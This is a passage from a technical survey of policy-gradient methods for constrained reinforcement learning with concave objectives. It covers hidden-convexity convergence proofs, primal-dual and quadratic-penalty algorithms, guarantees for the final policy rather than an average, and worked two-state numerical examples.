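Here L is the Lagrangian at the current multiplier, M is again the mismatch in state shares, and G(π) is the largest first-order gain. In the unconstrained example at p = 0.5, M is 2.75 and G is 0.224, so the bound is 0.615, while the true distance from the best entropy is 0.219.

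A projected gradient step raises the Lagrangian by an amount that depends on the length of the step, and G is small when the step is short. Together, these facts replace the lost equality if every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. They do not cover neural networks, where θ is a set of weights rather than a list of action probabilities.

### Hidden convexity

For general parameters, Ying and colleagues adapt an argument from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper. The argument relies on hidden convexity, a term Belomestny and colleagues use for problems that become convex under a nonlinear, invertible change of variables. Here that change is the map from θ to λ.

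The argument begins with smoothness. Suppose that the gradient of the Lagrangian in θ changes at a rate of at most ℓ. A gradient step of size 1/ℓ maximises the linear prediction minus (ℓ/2) times the squared length of the step. This quantity never exceeds the true Lagrangian, and at any point θ′ it lies at most ℓ‖θ′ − θ‖² below it. The new parameters θ⁺ therefore satisfy

L(θ⁺) ≥ L(θ′) − ℓ‖θ′ − θ‖² for every allowed θ′.

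So the gradient step does at least as well as any nearby θ′, minus a penalty for distance. The proof is free to choose θ′, and the algorithm never has to compute it. It chooses the parameters θ_ε whose occupancy measure lies a fraction ε of the way to the optimum:

λ(θ_ε) = (1−ε) λ(θ) + ε λ*.

Because L is concave in λ, its shortfall at θ_ε is at most 1−ε times the shortfall at θ. If a small change in λ never requires a change in θ more than ℓ_Θ times as long, then θ_ε is also close to θ. Two occupancy measures are at most √2 apart, so the distance from θ to θ_ε is at most √2·ε·ℓ_Θ. Substituting θ_ε for θ′ gives

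next shortfall ≤ (1−ε) · current shortfall + 2ε²ℓℓ_Θ².

In the example, the Lagrangian's shortfall is 0.0366 at θ = 0 with the multiplier fixed at 0.847. With ε = 0.1, the mixture has d = 0.194, which corresponds to p = 0.537 and θ = 0.149. This reduces the shortfall to 0.0293, below the upper bound of 0.0329 that concavity guarantees.

The inequality has the same form as the one for the conditional gradient method of Hazan and colleagues. That method mixes occupancy measures and requires storing a list of policies. Here the mixture appears only in the proof, and the algorithm takes ordinary gradient steps with a single policy.

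Zhang and colleagues applied the argument to problems without constraints, where the objective does not change between steps. They showed that the shortfall after k steps is at most a constant divided by k + 1. The argument also implies that every stationary point is a global optimum, because if the shortfall were positive, moving to θ_ε would raise the objective in proportion to ε, so the gradient could not be zero.

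For additive rewards and tabular policies, the result also cut the bound on the number of gradient steps from order 1/((1−γ)⁶ε²) to order 1/((1−γ)⁵ε), where ε is now the target error. At γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the new bound is 100 times smaller, apart from constants. When f is strongly concave in λ, the shortfall shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so some nonlinear objectives are easier to optimize than an ordinary return.

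### Rates with exact gradients

In the constrained problem, the price moves between steps and changes the Lagrangian. One price update shifts μ by at most η₂M_G, where M_G is an upper limit on the size of g, and this adds 2η₂M_G² to the right side of the inequality. Averaged over T iterations, the Lagrangian's shortfall is then at most

(initial shortfall)/(εT) + 2εℓℓ_Θ² + 2η₂M_G²/ε.

A small ε makes the middle term small but the other two large. Ying and colleagues balance the three terms by setting ε = T^(−1/3) and η₂ = T^(−2/3), so the bound shrinks as T^(−1/3).

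The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint, so the proof still has to bound each one separately. Strong duality gives f(λ) ≤ f* + μ*g(λ), so each unit of violation can raise the objective above f* by at most μ*. When the multiplier is μ* + 1, the penalty for each unit of violation therefore exceeds the gain by at least 1. The extra 1 in C₀ allows the multiplier to reach μ* + 1, so a persistent violation would show up as a shortfall in the Lagrangian. The average shortfall in f and the average violation both shrink as T^(−1/3).

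When f is strongly concave in λ, the rate improves to T^(−1/2). Strong concavity with constant σ adds (σ/2)ε(1−ε) times the squared distance between λ and λ* to the lower bound on f at the mixture. For ε up to σ/(σ + 2ℓℓ_Θ²), this added term outweighs the penalty for moving θ, so the middle term disappears and ε no longer has to shrink with T. The negative squared distance to an expert's measure is strongly concave, but a linear return is not. The entropy of the state shares generally isn't either, because two policies can have the same state shares and still choose different actions.

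Up to constants, an error of 0.01 takes a million iterations at the T^(−1/3) rate and 10,000 at the T^(−1/2) rate. The general theory of non-concave problems with a multiplier guarantees only a point with a small gradient, which may not be the optimum, after order 1/ε⁶ steps. For linear CMDPs, the T^(−1/3) rate improves on the T^(−1/4) known for the plain primal-dual gradient.

The constants, however, are large. Ying and colleagues quote an estimate of ℓ for softmax policies that contains 4/(1−γ)⁴ multiplied by constants of the policy and the objective. If those constants and ℓ_Θ all equal 1, the middle term alone requires more than 10¹⁷ iterations for an error of 0.1 at γ = 0.9, and the prescribed step size η₁ is below 1/40,000. The theorem establishes that the method reaches the global optimum and how the error scales with T, but users cannot work out from it how long to train.

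### Zero average violation

The T^(−1/3) bound allows a small average violation. To remove this violation, Ying and colleagues run the same algorithm with the tighter constraint g(λ) + δ ≤ 0 and call this version PDPG-0. If δ equals the bound on the average violation of the tighter constraint, the average violation of the original constraint is zero.

Tightening the constraint lowers the optimal objective only slightly. A mixture that puts weight δ/ξ on the Slater policy and the rest on the constrained optimum satisfies the tighter constraint by convexity, and by concavity it loses at most (δ/ξ)(f* − f(λ̃)). In the example with δ = 0.02, the cap falls to 0.28, the bound on the loss is 0.029, and the true loss is 0.018. Since δ shrinks as T^(−1/3), the objective keeps its rate.

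The tightening δ must be smaller than the slack ξ, so the theorem applies only when T is large enough for the violation bound to fall below ξ. With the constants above and ξ = 0.2, that takes more than 10¹⁶ iterations. In practice, a user would have to choose δ by trial and error.

Here g is averaged over all the policies in training, so a policy inside the limit can offset one outside it. Because g is convex and f is concave, the single policy with the averaged time shares satisfies the limit and does at least as well as the average. That policy is hard to compute in a large environment.

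### Sampled gradients and variance reduction

The theorems so far assume that the algorithm knows the gradient and g(λ) exactly. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction*, an extension that they revised in 2024, analyse a version that learns from runs. It collects only one run per iteration and updates a running estimate of the occupancy measure:

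λₜ = λ̂ + (1−αₜ)(λₜ₋₁ − w·λ̂).

Here λ̂ is the visit count from the new run, and w is the importance weight that reweights this run to represent the previous policy. If the policy has not changed, w is 1 and the formula becomes αₜλ̂ + (1−αₜ)λₜ₋₁. With αₜ = 1/(t+1), this is the plain average of all runs so far. When the policy changes, the term in brackets adjusts the old estimate to the new policy.

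The algorithm estimates the gradients of f and g in the same way, using pseudo-rewards from earlier iterations so that the errors in the two factors are uncorrelated. As in Barakat and co-workers' single-loop method, each step in θ has a fixed length, which keeps w bounded. The multiplier update uses g(λₜ), and the proof bounds the resulting bias by the error in λₜ.

After T iterations, the expected average objective shortfall and constraint violation are of order T^(−1/4). Each run needs about log T steps, so an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε⁴ samples. For T = 10,000 and γ = 0.9, the theorem uses runs of 44 steps, policy steps of length 0.01 and a dual step size of 0.001. The order 1/ε⁴ matches the best sample count that Ding and colleagues proved for natural gradients with a linear constraint. Without a constraint, the earlier variance-reduced method of Zhang and colleagues needed only about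 1/ε² samples under similar assumptions. Strong concavity does not improve the sampled rate, because steps of fixed length have to be so small that the extra curvature cannot offset the estimation errors.

Ying and colleagues tested the method on grids of 8 × 8 and 20 × 20 cells. The agent had to reach the opposite corner while its occupancy measure stayed close to that of a reference path. The method learned faster and earned higher returns than the same algorithm with αₜ = 1, which uses only the latest run. Averaging 100 runs per iteration with αₜ = 1 helped only a little, despite using 100 times the data.

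The comparison's design weakens this evidence. On the smaller grid, the curves average over 12 settings with four different distance limits, so they mix results from different problems. On the larger grid, the curves show only the best 12 of 60 settings, so a user who does not know the best settings in advance may do worse.

### When a network can meet the assumption

The proof depends on finding θ_ε close to θ. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues ensured this by assuming that the map from θ to λ is one-to-one on the whole parameter set and that its inverse stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Ying and colleagues assume only that the map is one-to-one in a neighborhood of each θ, that the local inverse stretches distances by at most ℓ_Θ, the same constant for every θ, and that the mixture (1−ε)λ(θ) + ελ* lies in the domain of this local inverse for all ε up to some fixed size.

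The assumption holds if the parameters θ are the action probabilities and every policy spends at least a share d₀ of its time in each state. Then ℓ_Θ is at most √(2(1+A))/d₀, where A is the number of actions. d₀ is at least 1−γ times the smallest starting probability. With 40,000 states, five actions, a uniform start and γ = 0.9, these bounds only guarantee that ℓ_Θ is below 1.4 million, and the convergence bound contains ℓ_Θ².

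In a softmax policy with one score per state-action pair, adding the same number to all scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Ying and colleagues use this to show that the map from parameters to occupancy measures is not one-to-one globally, and state that their local assumption accommodates softmax policies. However, the added number can be arbitrarily small, so the map is not one-to-one in any neighbourhood either. Fixing one score per state at zero removes the redundancy. The redundancy does not affect the proof, which requires only some θ_ε close to θ with the right occupancy measure, not a unique one.

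Probabilities near zero are a more serious problem, because in the two-state example ℓ_Θ is finite only if θ stays bounded. Restricting θ to between 0 and 3 keeps any small change in θ below 14 times the corresponding change in d. The occupancy d can then range from 0.18 to 0.70, which includes the optimum at 0.3.

This works because the optimal policy randomises in A. If the optimal policy takes one action with certainty in some state, no finite softmax parameter attains it, and the mixture moves towards a point outside the range. Optimal policies of linear CMDPs are deterministic in almost all states, since each constraint adds at most one extra action. An entropy objective favours randomised policies and so fits the assumption better, but its optimum need not be random in every state.

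For a neural network, the number of weights also matters. On a grid with 200,000 state-action pairs and 40,000 flow equations, Λ has up to 160,000 independent directions. A network with fewer weights cannot move λ in all of them, so the mixture will usually lie outside the measures it can produce. With at least that many weights, the requirement becomes a condition on the Jacobian J. At every policy met in training, the network must produce any small change in λ with a change in its weights at most ℓ_Θ times as large. A very wide network whose policy stays random might satisfy this condition. Nobody can check it for all θ in advance, and the bound has no term for a network that satisfies it only approximately.

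### The navigation experiment

Ying and colleagues tested PDPG on the navigation task with the 200 × 200 grid. The agent is rewarded as it approaches a target and penalized for entering a region in the middle. Two routes around the region have high rewards. A demonstration λ₀ follows one path to the target, and the constraint requires ‖λ − λ₀‖ ≤ 0.2. Each iteration used ten runs of 25 steps. As intended, the learned policy took the high-reward route closer to the demonstration.

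A limit on the distance from a safe policy restricts the start of a run much more than its end, because a discounted occupancy measure gives early steps the most weight. At γ = 0.9, two fixed paths that never repeat a state-action pair and have none in common are 0.32 apart, which violates a limit of 0.2. If they share their first five steps, the distance falls to 0.19 and the constraint holds, however different the rest of the paths are. A user who cares about the later steps needs a γ closer to 1, but all such distances then shrink, so the limit has to be lowered too.

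The experiment shows that the algorithm can work well when the assumptions of its theory do not hold. If the network takes the two coordinates as input and outputs five scores, its two layers of 64 neurons have about 4,700 weights, far fewer than the 160,000 directions of Λ. The gradients were estimated from samples, while the theorems for PDPG assume exact ones. The distance ‖λ − λ₀‖ is not smooth at λ = λ₀, although the squared distance with a limit of 0.04 would be smooth and allow the same policies. Ying and colleagues did not compare PDPG with another method on this task.

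### Methods that search over λ

Algorithms that work directly on the occupancy measure avoid the map from θ to λ and the assumptions about it. The algorithm in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) learns a model of the transitions while acting, then solves the convex problem in that model with a slightly tighter constraint. The tightening absorbs errors in the model and the randomness of the environment. The algorithm provably achieves zero constraint violation and an average shortfall of order 1/√T after T interactions. It is limited to state spaces small enough to fit in a table and requires a solution in the interior of the feasible set, a condition similar to Slater's.

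Another approach treats the flow equations as further constraints, with one multiplier for each state. The algorithm then needs no model, but its answer satisfies the equations only approximately, and numbers that violate them are not the occupancy measure of any policy. Suppose that in the example the algorithm returns λ(A, stay) = 0.225, λ(A, go) = 0.075 and 0.7 for B. The share of time in A appears to be exactly 0.3, and the flow equation for A is off by only 0.0025. But the recovery rule gives p = 0.75, and an agent following this policy spends 30.8 per cent of its time in A, which exceeds the limit.

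*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) deals with this problem for linear rewards and costs. It tightens the constraint and guarantees that the recovered policy is within ε of the optimum with zero violation. Bai and co-workers extended the approach to concave objectives in the method that Ying and colleagues cite. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* points out that these guarantees use a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any state-action pair the algorithm queries. An agent that must reach a state before it can try an action there does not have such a simulator.

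Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Duality*, extend the search for a policy to large or continuous state spaces. They replace λ with a short vector Ψ, which holds the average value of each feature at each step of a fixed-length episode, and require f and g to depend on the policy only through Ψ. The squared distance to an expert's average features meets this requirement, but the entropy of the state visitation distribution generally does not.

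Their method uses two kinds of duality. The Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective, and Fenchel conjugates then make both functions linear:

f(Ψ) − μg(Ψ) = min over z and w of [ (z − μw)·Ψ − f*(z) + μg*(w) ].

For fixed z, w and μ, the expression in brackets is an ordinary return, with a reward of z − μw for each unit of a feature. In the example with the constraint (d − 0.1)² ≤ 0.04, the multiplier at the optimum is 2.12 and w is 0.4. Their product is 0.847, the same penalty on time in A as when the constraint is d ≤ 0.3.

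Between episodes, the algorithm updates z, w and μ by gradient steps. It then plans a policy for the new reward under the most favourable transition model that fits the data so far, which leads the agent to explore. Over T episodes, the total shortfall and the total violation grow only as √T, so their per-episode averages shrink as 1/√T. Li and colleagues prove this for environments where the next state is a linear function of known features plus Gaussian noise, and for environments where the transition probabilities have a low-rank form with unknown features from a known finite class.

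| Method | Searches over | Data for error ε | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, exact gradients | θ | order 1/ε³ iterations, 1/ε² if f is strongly concave | well-behaved map from θ to λ |
| Ying and colleagues, variance-reduced | θ | about 1/ε⁴ samples | the same, plus smooth f and g |
| Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal | λ, in a learned model | about 1/ε² interactions | small state space |
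| Bai and co-workers | λ | about 1/ε² samples | small state space, simulator |
| Li and colleagues | average features | order 1/ε² episodes | structured transitions, optimistic planner |

For a problem with a few thousand state-action pairs, the methods that search over λ have stronger guarantees and need no assumption about θ. Li and colleagues extend the 1/ε² order to larger spaces, but they assume an oracle that finds the best policy over all plausible models, which is a hard optimisation problem, and their guarantee applies to a mixture of the T policies. A policy network trained by PDPG runs without the oracle or the mixture, but its guarantee depends on a property of the network that is very hard to verify.

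## From average guarantees to a single final policy, 2025 to 2026

Users who train a policy network with PDPG normally deploy the network from the last iteration. Ying and colleagues bound the objective and the constraint only on average over all the policies produced in training, so their bounds do not apply to that network. In 2025 and 2026, two overlapping groups of researchers criticised this gap and proved guarantees for a single policy.

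### How violations cancel

Take the entropy problem with the cap d ≤ 0.3, and suppose that training alternates between the policy that goes at once (d = 0.1) and the policy with p = 8/9 (d = 0.5). The constraint values d − 0.3 are −0.2 and 0.2, so the average violation is zero, although half of the policies exceed the cap by 0.2. Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*, call this a serious limitation of the earlier guarantee, which bounds

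[ average of g(λₜ) ]₊, where [x]₊ means max(0, x).

A stricter measure takes the positive part before averaging:

average of [ g(λₜ) ]₊.

In the example the first quantity is 0 and the second is 0.1.

How much an average can hide depends on the objective. In the budget problem, where the objective was linear, policies with d = 0.1 and d = 0.9 had a perfect average return and a perfect average cost. Entropy limits the damage, because its second derivative in d is never above −4. At the optimal multiplier of 0.847, every policy therefore satisfies

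f − 0.847 · g ≤ f* − 2(d − 0.3)².

Averaging this over training shows that the mean of (d − 0.3)² is at most the sum of half the average shortfall and 0.42 times the average violation. The alternating policies have an average entropy of 0.509, and its shortfall of 0.102 from the constrained optimum of 0.611 shows that they are spread out. If training reduced the average shortfall to 0.01 with no average violation, the typical distance from d = 0.3 would be at most 0.07. Cancellation is thus a serious problem for linear objectives but a milder one for strongly concave objectives.

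Averaging the parameters of the alternating policies does not solve the problem. The mean of p = 0 and p = 8/9 is p = 4/9, for which d is only 0.167. With softmax parameters, d can instead be too high. The policies θ = 2.4 and θ = 10 have an average d of 0.79, but their midpoint, θ = 6.2, has d = 0.98, which would violate a cap of 0.8.

Averaging λ itself does work. The two occupancy measures average to 0.222 for staying in A, 0.078 for going and 0.7 for B, and the recovery rule turns these into p = 20/27, the constrained optimum. With policy networks, though, this again requires estimating the state shares of every stored policy, which is difficult.

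Fatkhullin and colleagues add that sampling from the iterates does not, in general, give a near-optimal solution either. For an MDP this is true only if the user draws one policy and keeps it, because drawing a new policy for every run reproduces the averaged λ. In this example, a user who draws once has an even chance of deploying the policy that spends half its time in A.

### A sequence of convex subproblems

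Fatkhullin and colleagues replace the non-convex problem in θ with a sequence of convex ones. From the current parameters θₖ, their proximal method looks for the next parameters by solving

maximise f(λ(θ)) − (q/2)‖θ − θₖ‖²

subject to g(λ(θ)) + (q/2)‖θ − θₖ‖² ≤ ε.

The quadratic terms keep θ near θₖ. If the weight q is large enough, their curvature outweighs the nonconvexity caused by the map from θ to λ, and the subproblem is convex in θ itself. In the two-state example, any q above 0.2 is enough. The ε on the right-hand side loosens the limit by about the target error.

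Methods for convex constrained problems work best when some point satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The current θₖ may have none, since it can lie right at the edge of the loosened limit. Hidden convexity supplies a suitable point nearby. Let θ_α be the parameters whose occupancy measure lies a fraction α of the way from λ(θₖ) to the optimum λ*. Because g is convex and λ* satisfies g ≤ 0, the value of g at θ_α is at most (1−α)ε. Under the same assumption about ℓ_Θ that Ying and colleagues make, the quadratic term adds at most qα²ℓ_Θ². The left side of the subproblem's constraint is therefore at most

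ε − αε + qα²ℓ_Θ².

With α = ε/(2qℓ_Θ²), this equals ε − αε/2, so the subproblem always has slack of at least αε/2, even if the original problem does not satisfy Slater's condition.

For example, let ε = 0.01 and q = 1, and suppose the current policy has d = 0.31, which uses up the loosened cap. Halfway to the optimum, at d = 0.305, θ has moved by 0.031, and the quadratic term is 0.0005. The constraint value is 0.0055, which leaves a slack of 0.0045. The algorithm never computes this point, which appears only in the proof.

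The same point bounds the progress of each round. It is an allowed choice in the subproblem, so the exact solution scores at least as well, and

next shortfall ≤ (1−α) · current shortfall + qα²ℓ_Θ² + error of the inner solver.

Apart from the last term, this inequality also appears in the proofs of Zhang and colleagues and Ying and colleagues. Here it gives a bound for the last parameters because the objective f stays the same between rounds, unlike a Lagrangian, which changes with its multiplier. About (1/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds are enough, and the policy at the end of every round is within the loosened limit.

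The method can solve each subproblem with a switching subgradient rule. If the current inner point satisfies the constraint up to a small tolerance, the rule takes a step that improves the objective. Otherwise it takes a step that reduces the constraint value. The solver returns a weighted average of the inner points that met the tolerance. Averaging parameters failed for the alternating policies, but it works here because the subproblem is convex in θ. Each subproblem takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, so the total is about 1/ε³ evaluations of f, g and their subgradients. This count holds even if f and g are not smooth, and it matches the best count that Fatkhullin and colleagues know for unconstrained problems.

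For smooth f and g, an accelerated inner solver lowers the total to about 1/ε². The solver's computation grows with the square root of the subproblem's multiplier, which can be as large as 1/ε² because the slack may be only of order ε². If some policy satisfies the original constraint with slack ξ, the multipliers stay smaller and the total falls to about 1/(ξε).

A different algorithm, a bundle-level method, achieves the order 1/ε without any dependence on ξ. At each step it moves to the nearest θ at which the linear approximations of f and g close a given fraction of the remaining gap. A plain version of this rule can fail on hidden convex functions. For example, minimising 1 − cos(πx) for x between −0.95 and 0.95 is a convex problem in u = sin(πx/2), where the function equals 2u². Starting at x = 0.891, the plain rule follows its linear approximation too far and jumps to −0.95, one of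 the two worst points, then alternates between −0.95 and 0.95 forever. Fatkhullin and colleagues relax the linear conditions slightly to allow for curvature, so the first step ends at −0.24 instead.

The bundle-level count of 1/ε requires knowing the optimal value f*. Without it, an outer loop searches for f*, and the count becomes about μ̄/ε, where μ̄ is a known upper bound on the optimal multiplier. Strong duality must also hold. In this version, the algorithm returns the recorded policy with the best value of f − μ̄[g]₊, which may not be the last policy.

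All these results assume that one change of variables makes both the objective and the constraint convex. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general when each needs its own change of variables, even though each then satisfies a form of gradient domination. A convex CMDP meets the assumption because f and g are functions of the same λ. A CMDP whose cost has its own discount factor does not, because that cost is linear in a different occupancy measure. The convergence proofs therefore do not cover such CMDPs, but the hardness proof, which encodes integer programs, does not show that they are hard.

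Fatkhullin and colleagues tested the methods on a two-variable least-squares problem and on geometric programs, but not on an MDP. Geometric programs are built from products of powers and become convex in the logarithms of the variables. On a geometric program with 100 variables, all four methods satisfied the constraint to within a few thousandths. Three of them also reached the optimum, but the version with switching subgradients did not reach it within its budget of 1,210 evaluations. The algorithms used exact gradients and constraint values, whereas an agent would have to estimate both from runs. Fatkhullin and colleagues describe their algorithms as fairly complicated and name a simple single-loop method as a goal for further work.

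### A quadratic penalty in place of a multiplier

Wolf and colleagues propose a single-loop method, policy gradient penalty (PGP), for maximising the entropy of the state-action shares under a convex constraint. It drops the multiplier and follows the gradient of

f(λ(θ)) − β [ g(λ(θ)) ]₊²,

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. By the chain rule, the pseudo-reward of this objective is

∇f(λ) − 2β [g(λ)]₊ ∇g(λ).

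Each iteration applies the plug-in estimator twice to the same batch of runs, once with the objective's pseudo-reward and once with the penalty's, and adds the two gradients. Because REINFORCE is linear in the reward, this is the same as applying the estimator once with the sum of the two pseudo-rewards.

The factor 2β[g]₊ replaces the multiplier μ in PDPG. The multiplier's lag makes the policy overshoot, but the penalty depends only on the current violation and vanishes as soon as the policy is back inside the limit. However, the best policy for the penalised objective always lies slightly outside any binding limit, because the penalty has zero slope at the limit. The table gives this policy for the cap of 0.3 and the entropy of the state shares.

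| β | d at the penalised optimum | Excess over the cap | Entropy | 2β × excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.134 | 0.684 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.334 | 0.034 | 0.637 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.304 | 0.004 | 0.614 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.3004 | 0.0004 | 0.611 | 0.845 |

The last column approaches the optimal multiplier, 0.847. The excess is roughly 0.847/(2β), so β must grow as 1/ε to reduce the excess to ε. A user who cannot accept any excess could tighten the cap in advance, as in PDPG-0. With β = 100, a cap of 0.2958 puts the penalised optimum at d = 0.3.

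A penalty proportional to [g]₊, rather than its square, would avoid the excess at a finite β. In the example, any β above 0.847 would give d = 0.3 exactly. But this penalty has a kink at the constraint limit, and the convergence proof for PGP requires a smooth objective. For problems that are already nonsmooth, Wolf and colleagues find the unsquared penalty better. With proximal subproblems and exact subgradients, it needs about 1/ε³ evaluations, compared with 1/ε⁶ for the squared penalty.

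### From the penalised objective to the final policy

The proof first treats β as fixed. It uses hidden convexity as the earlier proofs do and adds the sampling errors. For a batch of B runs, the plug-in bias of the estimated gradient is at most of order 1/√B, apart from a small error from truncating the runs. The result bounds the last policy's expected shortfall in the penalised objective. The bound also holds for every later policy, so it does not require stopping at a particular iteration. This part of the proof does not use duality.

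Strong duality then separates the objective from the constraint. It implies f(λ) ≤ f* + μ*s, where s = [g(λ)]₊ is the violation. If the penalised objective is within δ of f*, then f − βs² ≥ f* − δ, and combining the two inequalities gives βs² − μ*s ≤ δ, or

s ≤ ( μ* + √(μ*² + 4βδ) ) / (2β).

With β = 100 and δ = 0.01 in the example, the violation is at most 0.015. Setting β in proportion to 1/ε and δ to 1/β makes the expected violation and the expected error in the objective both at most ε. These are averages over training runs, so a single run can still end with a larger violation.

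The strong penalty increases the number of runs needed for training. The curvature of the objective grows with β, so the step size has to shrink, and the method needs about 1/ε² iterations. The penalty's pseudo-reward also magnifies errors in the estimate of λ by a factor of β, so each iteration needs about 1/ε⁴ runs. The total is about 1/ε⁶ runs, each with a length of order ln(1/ε).

| Method | Cost for error ε | Bound applies to | Main conditions |
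|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual with variance reduction | about 1/ε⁴ runs | average over training | Slater's condition |
| Proximal, not smooth | about 1/ε³ exact evaluations | last policy | nearly feasible start |
| Proximal, smooth | about 1/ε² exact evaluations, or 1/(ξε) with slack ξ | last policy | nearly feasible start |
| Bundle-level, smooth | about 1/ε exact evaluations | last or best recorded policy | known f*, or strong duality and a bound on the multiplier |
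| Quadratic penalty (PGP) | about 1/ε⁶ runs | last policy | strong duality |

All five rows also assume that small changes in λ need only small changes in θ. At ε = 0.01 and with all constants ignored, the bound for PGP is 10¹² runs, ten thousand times the bound for the primal-dual method. Both are upper bounds, so a guarantee for the final policy may need fewer runs, and Wolf and colleagues expect that variance reduction would lower their bound. The primal-dual guarantee holds only on average. The 1/ε⁶ bound also treats the number of state-action pairs as fixed. A version that tracks this number includes its cube, which adds a factor of about 260,000 for an environment with 16 states and four actions.

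Wolf and colleagues assume a finite optimal multiplier but not Slater's condition, which is one way to guarantee it. Suppose the cap in the example were d ≤ 0.1, so that only the policy that goes at once satisfied it. No policy would satisfy the cap strictly, so Slater's condition would fail, yet any multiplier above ln 9, about 2.2, would work. Whether a finite multiplier exists can also depend on how the designer writes the constraint. To force d = 0.3, one could write |d − 0.3| ≤ 0, for which any multiplier of at least 0.847 works, but this function is not smooth. The smooth version (d − 0.3)² ≤ 0 has no finite multiplier, because its slope at d = 0.3 is zero while the entropy's slope is not.

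They also verify the assumption about θ and λ for a softmax policy with one score per state-action pair. They fix one score in each state at zero and keep the others between −R and R. These bounds amount to linear inequalities between the entries of λ, so the occupancy measures of the policies form a convex set. The starting distribution must give every state a positive probability. With R of order ln(1/ε), the policies come within ε of any policy, including deterministic ones.

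In this last step, R has to grow as ε shrinks if an optimal policy never takes some action. ℓ_Θ grows with R, at least as fast as 1/ε in the two-state example. The bound on the total number of runs contains ℓ_Θ to the fourth power, so the count of 1/ε⁶ is accurate only when ℓ_Θ stays fixed. ℓ_Θ can usually stay fixed for the entropy of the state-action shares. The slope of this entropy is infinite where a share is zero, so the optimum gives every action some probability unless the constraint rules the action out.

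### Tests on a grid world and a cart

The main experiments compare PGP with the variance-reduced primal-dual method of Ying and colleagues on two exploration tasks with linear constraints. The grid world is a version of Frozen Lake with four holes in the centre. The cost is 50 in a hole and −0.001 elsewhere, and its average must not exceed zero, so the agent can spend up to about 0.002 per cent of its time in the holes. Wolf and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and checked every policy from the last 1,000 training epochs.

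In the other task, SafeCartpole, the agent drives a cart with a pole hanging from it and must keep the cart within two units of the centre. To explore well, it has to swing the pole up, which needs fast movements in a narrow space. The theory does not cover this task, which has continuous states and actions. The agent estimates λ with a mixture of 16 Gaussians, fitted by maximum likelihood as Barakat and colleagues proposed. The comparison covers five seeds and the last 500 epochs.

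| Share of late policies that | PGP | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| exceed the grid world's limit by at most 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| exceed the grid world's limit by at most 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| exceed SafeCartpole's limit by at most 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| exceed SafeCartpole's limit by at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| keep the pole up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

The primal-dual method's constraint values oscillated around the limit until the end of training, while PGP's settled near it. PGP's entropy was slightly below that of an agent without constraints. About half of the late primal-dual policies were outside the tolerance of 0.01, much as in the alternating example.

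The grid-world comparison was fair to the baseline. Wolf and colleagues tried seven values for each of its two step sizes and its variance-reduction parameter, along with three batch sizes, and showed the best configuration. That configuration did not use variance reduction, although Ying and colleagues had found in their own tests that it speeds up learning.

The curvature of the entropy objective damps such oscillation, but how strongly depends on the scale of the cost. In the two-state example, the primal-dual method with step sizes 5 and 0.5 settled at the constrained optimum. With the same step sizes but the cap written as 4(d − 0.3) ≤ 0, a small error grows by about 18 per cent per iteration. This is because the violation affects the multiplier four times as strongly, and the multiplier affects the policy four times as strongly. A cost of 50 per hole therefore makes the step sizes hard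 to tune, and estimating gradients from batches of eight runs adds noise.

PGP also depends on the scale of the cost, since multiplying a cost by four multiplies the squared penalty by 16. But overestimating β does little harm. On the grid world, the final entropy hardly changed once β was large enough to enforce the limit. A larger β mainly slowed training, which took 2,200 epochs at β = 0.005 and 10,000 at β = 100. Batches of eight runs worked well, although eight is far fewer than the 1/ε⁴ in the theory.

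The 2,500 policies behind the SafeCartpole percentages come from only five independent runs, and successive policies within a run are very similar, so the percentages are less certain than the number of policies suggests. Both comparisons use linear constraints, so they show that the penalty helps with a nonlinear objective but not whether it helps with a nonlinear constraint.

Wolf and colleagues did run PGP with nonlinear constraints, but without comparing it to another method. On the grid world, they limited the distance between λ and the occupancy measure of a reference path to 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. In a continuous task where the agent steers a point mass in a plane, they limited the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy that always heads for the centre. In both tasks, looser limits produced policies that explored more widely, as expected.

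### Final-policy results for linear constraints

Researchers had studied final-policy guarantees for linear CMDPs for several years before 2025, and their results are sharper. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* compares these results by the number of policy-gradient evaluations. The table below lists some of them for policies with one parameter per state-action pair.

| Method | Year | Evaluations for error ε | Must every state be a possible start? | Main limitation |
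|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised primal-dual | 2023 | about 1/ε⁶ | yes | one constraint, restricted action probabilities |
| Optimistic primal-dual | 2023 | order ln(1/ε) | yes | one constraint, a constant that may be unbounded |
| Regularised primal-dual, finite length | 2024 | order 1/ε¹⁰ | no | runs of fixed length only |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 2026 | order 1/ε⁶ | yes | a subproblem to solve in every round |
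| Dual descent | 2026 | about 1/ε² | no | a subproblem to solve in every round |
| Dual descent with one inner step | 2026 | about 1/ε³·⁵ | no | accurate solution of the first subproblem |

The two 2023 methods come from Ding and colleagues' last-iterate paper, and the 2024 method comes from Müller and colleagues. *ReLOAD* also proves that the final policy converges, but gives no rate. PGP's 1/ε² iterations match the best dual descent method in gradient evaluations, so most of its 1/ε⁶ comes from estimating λ and the gradient from runs. The linear results don't count the runs needed for these estimates.

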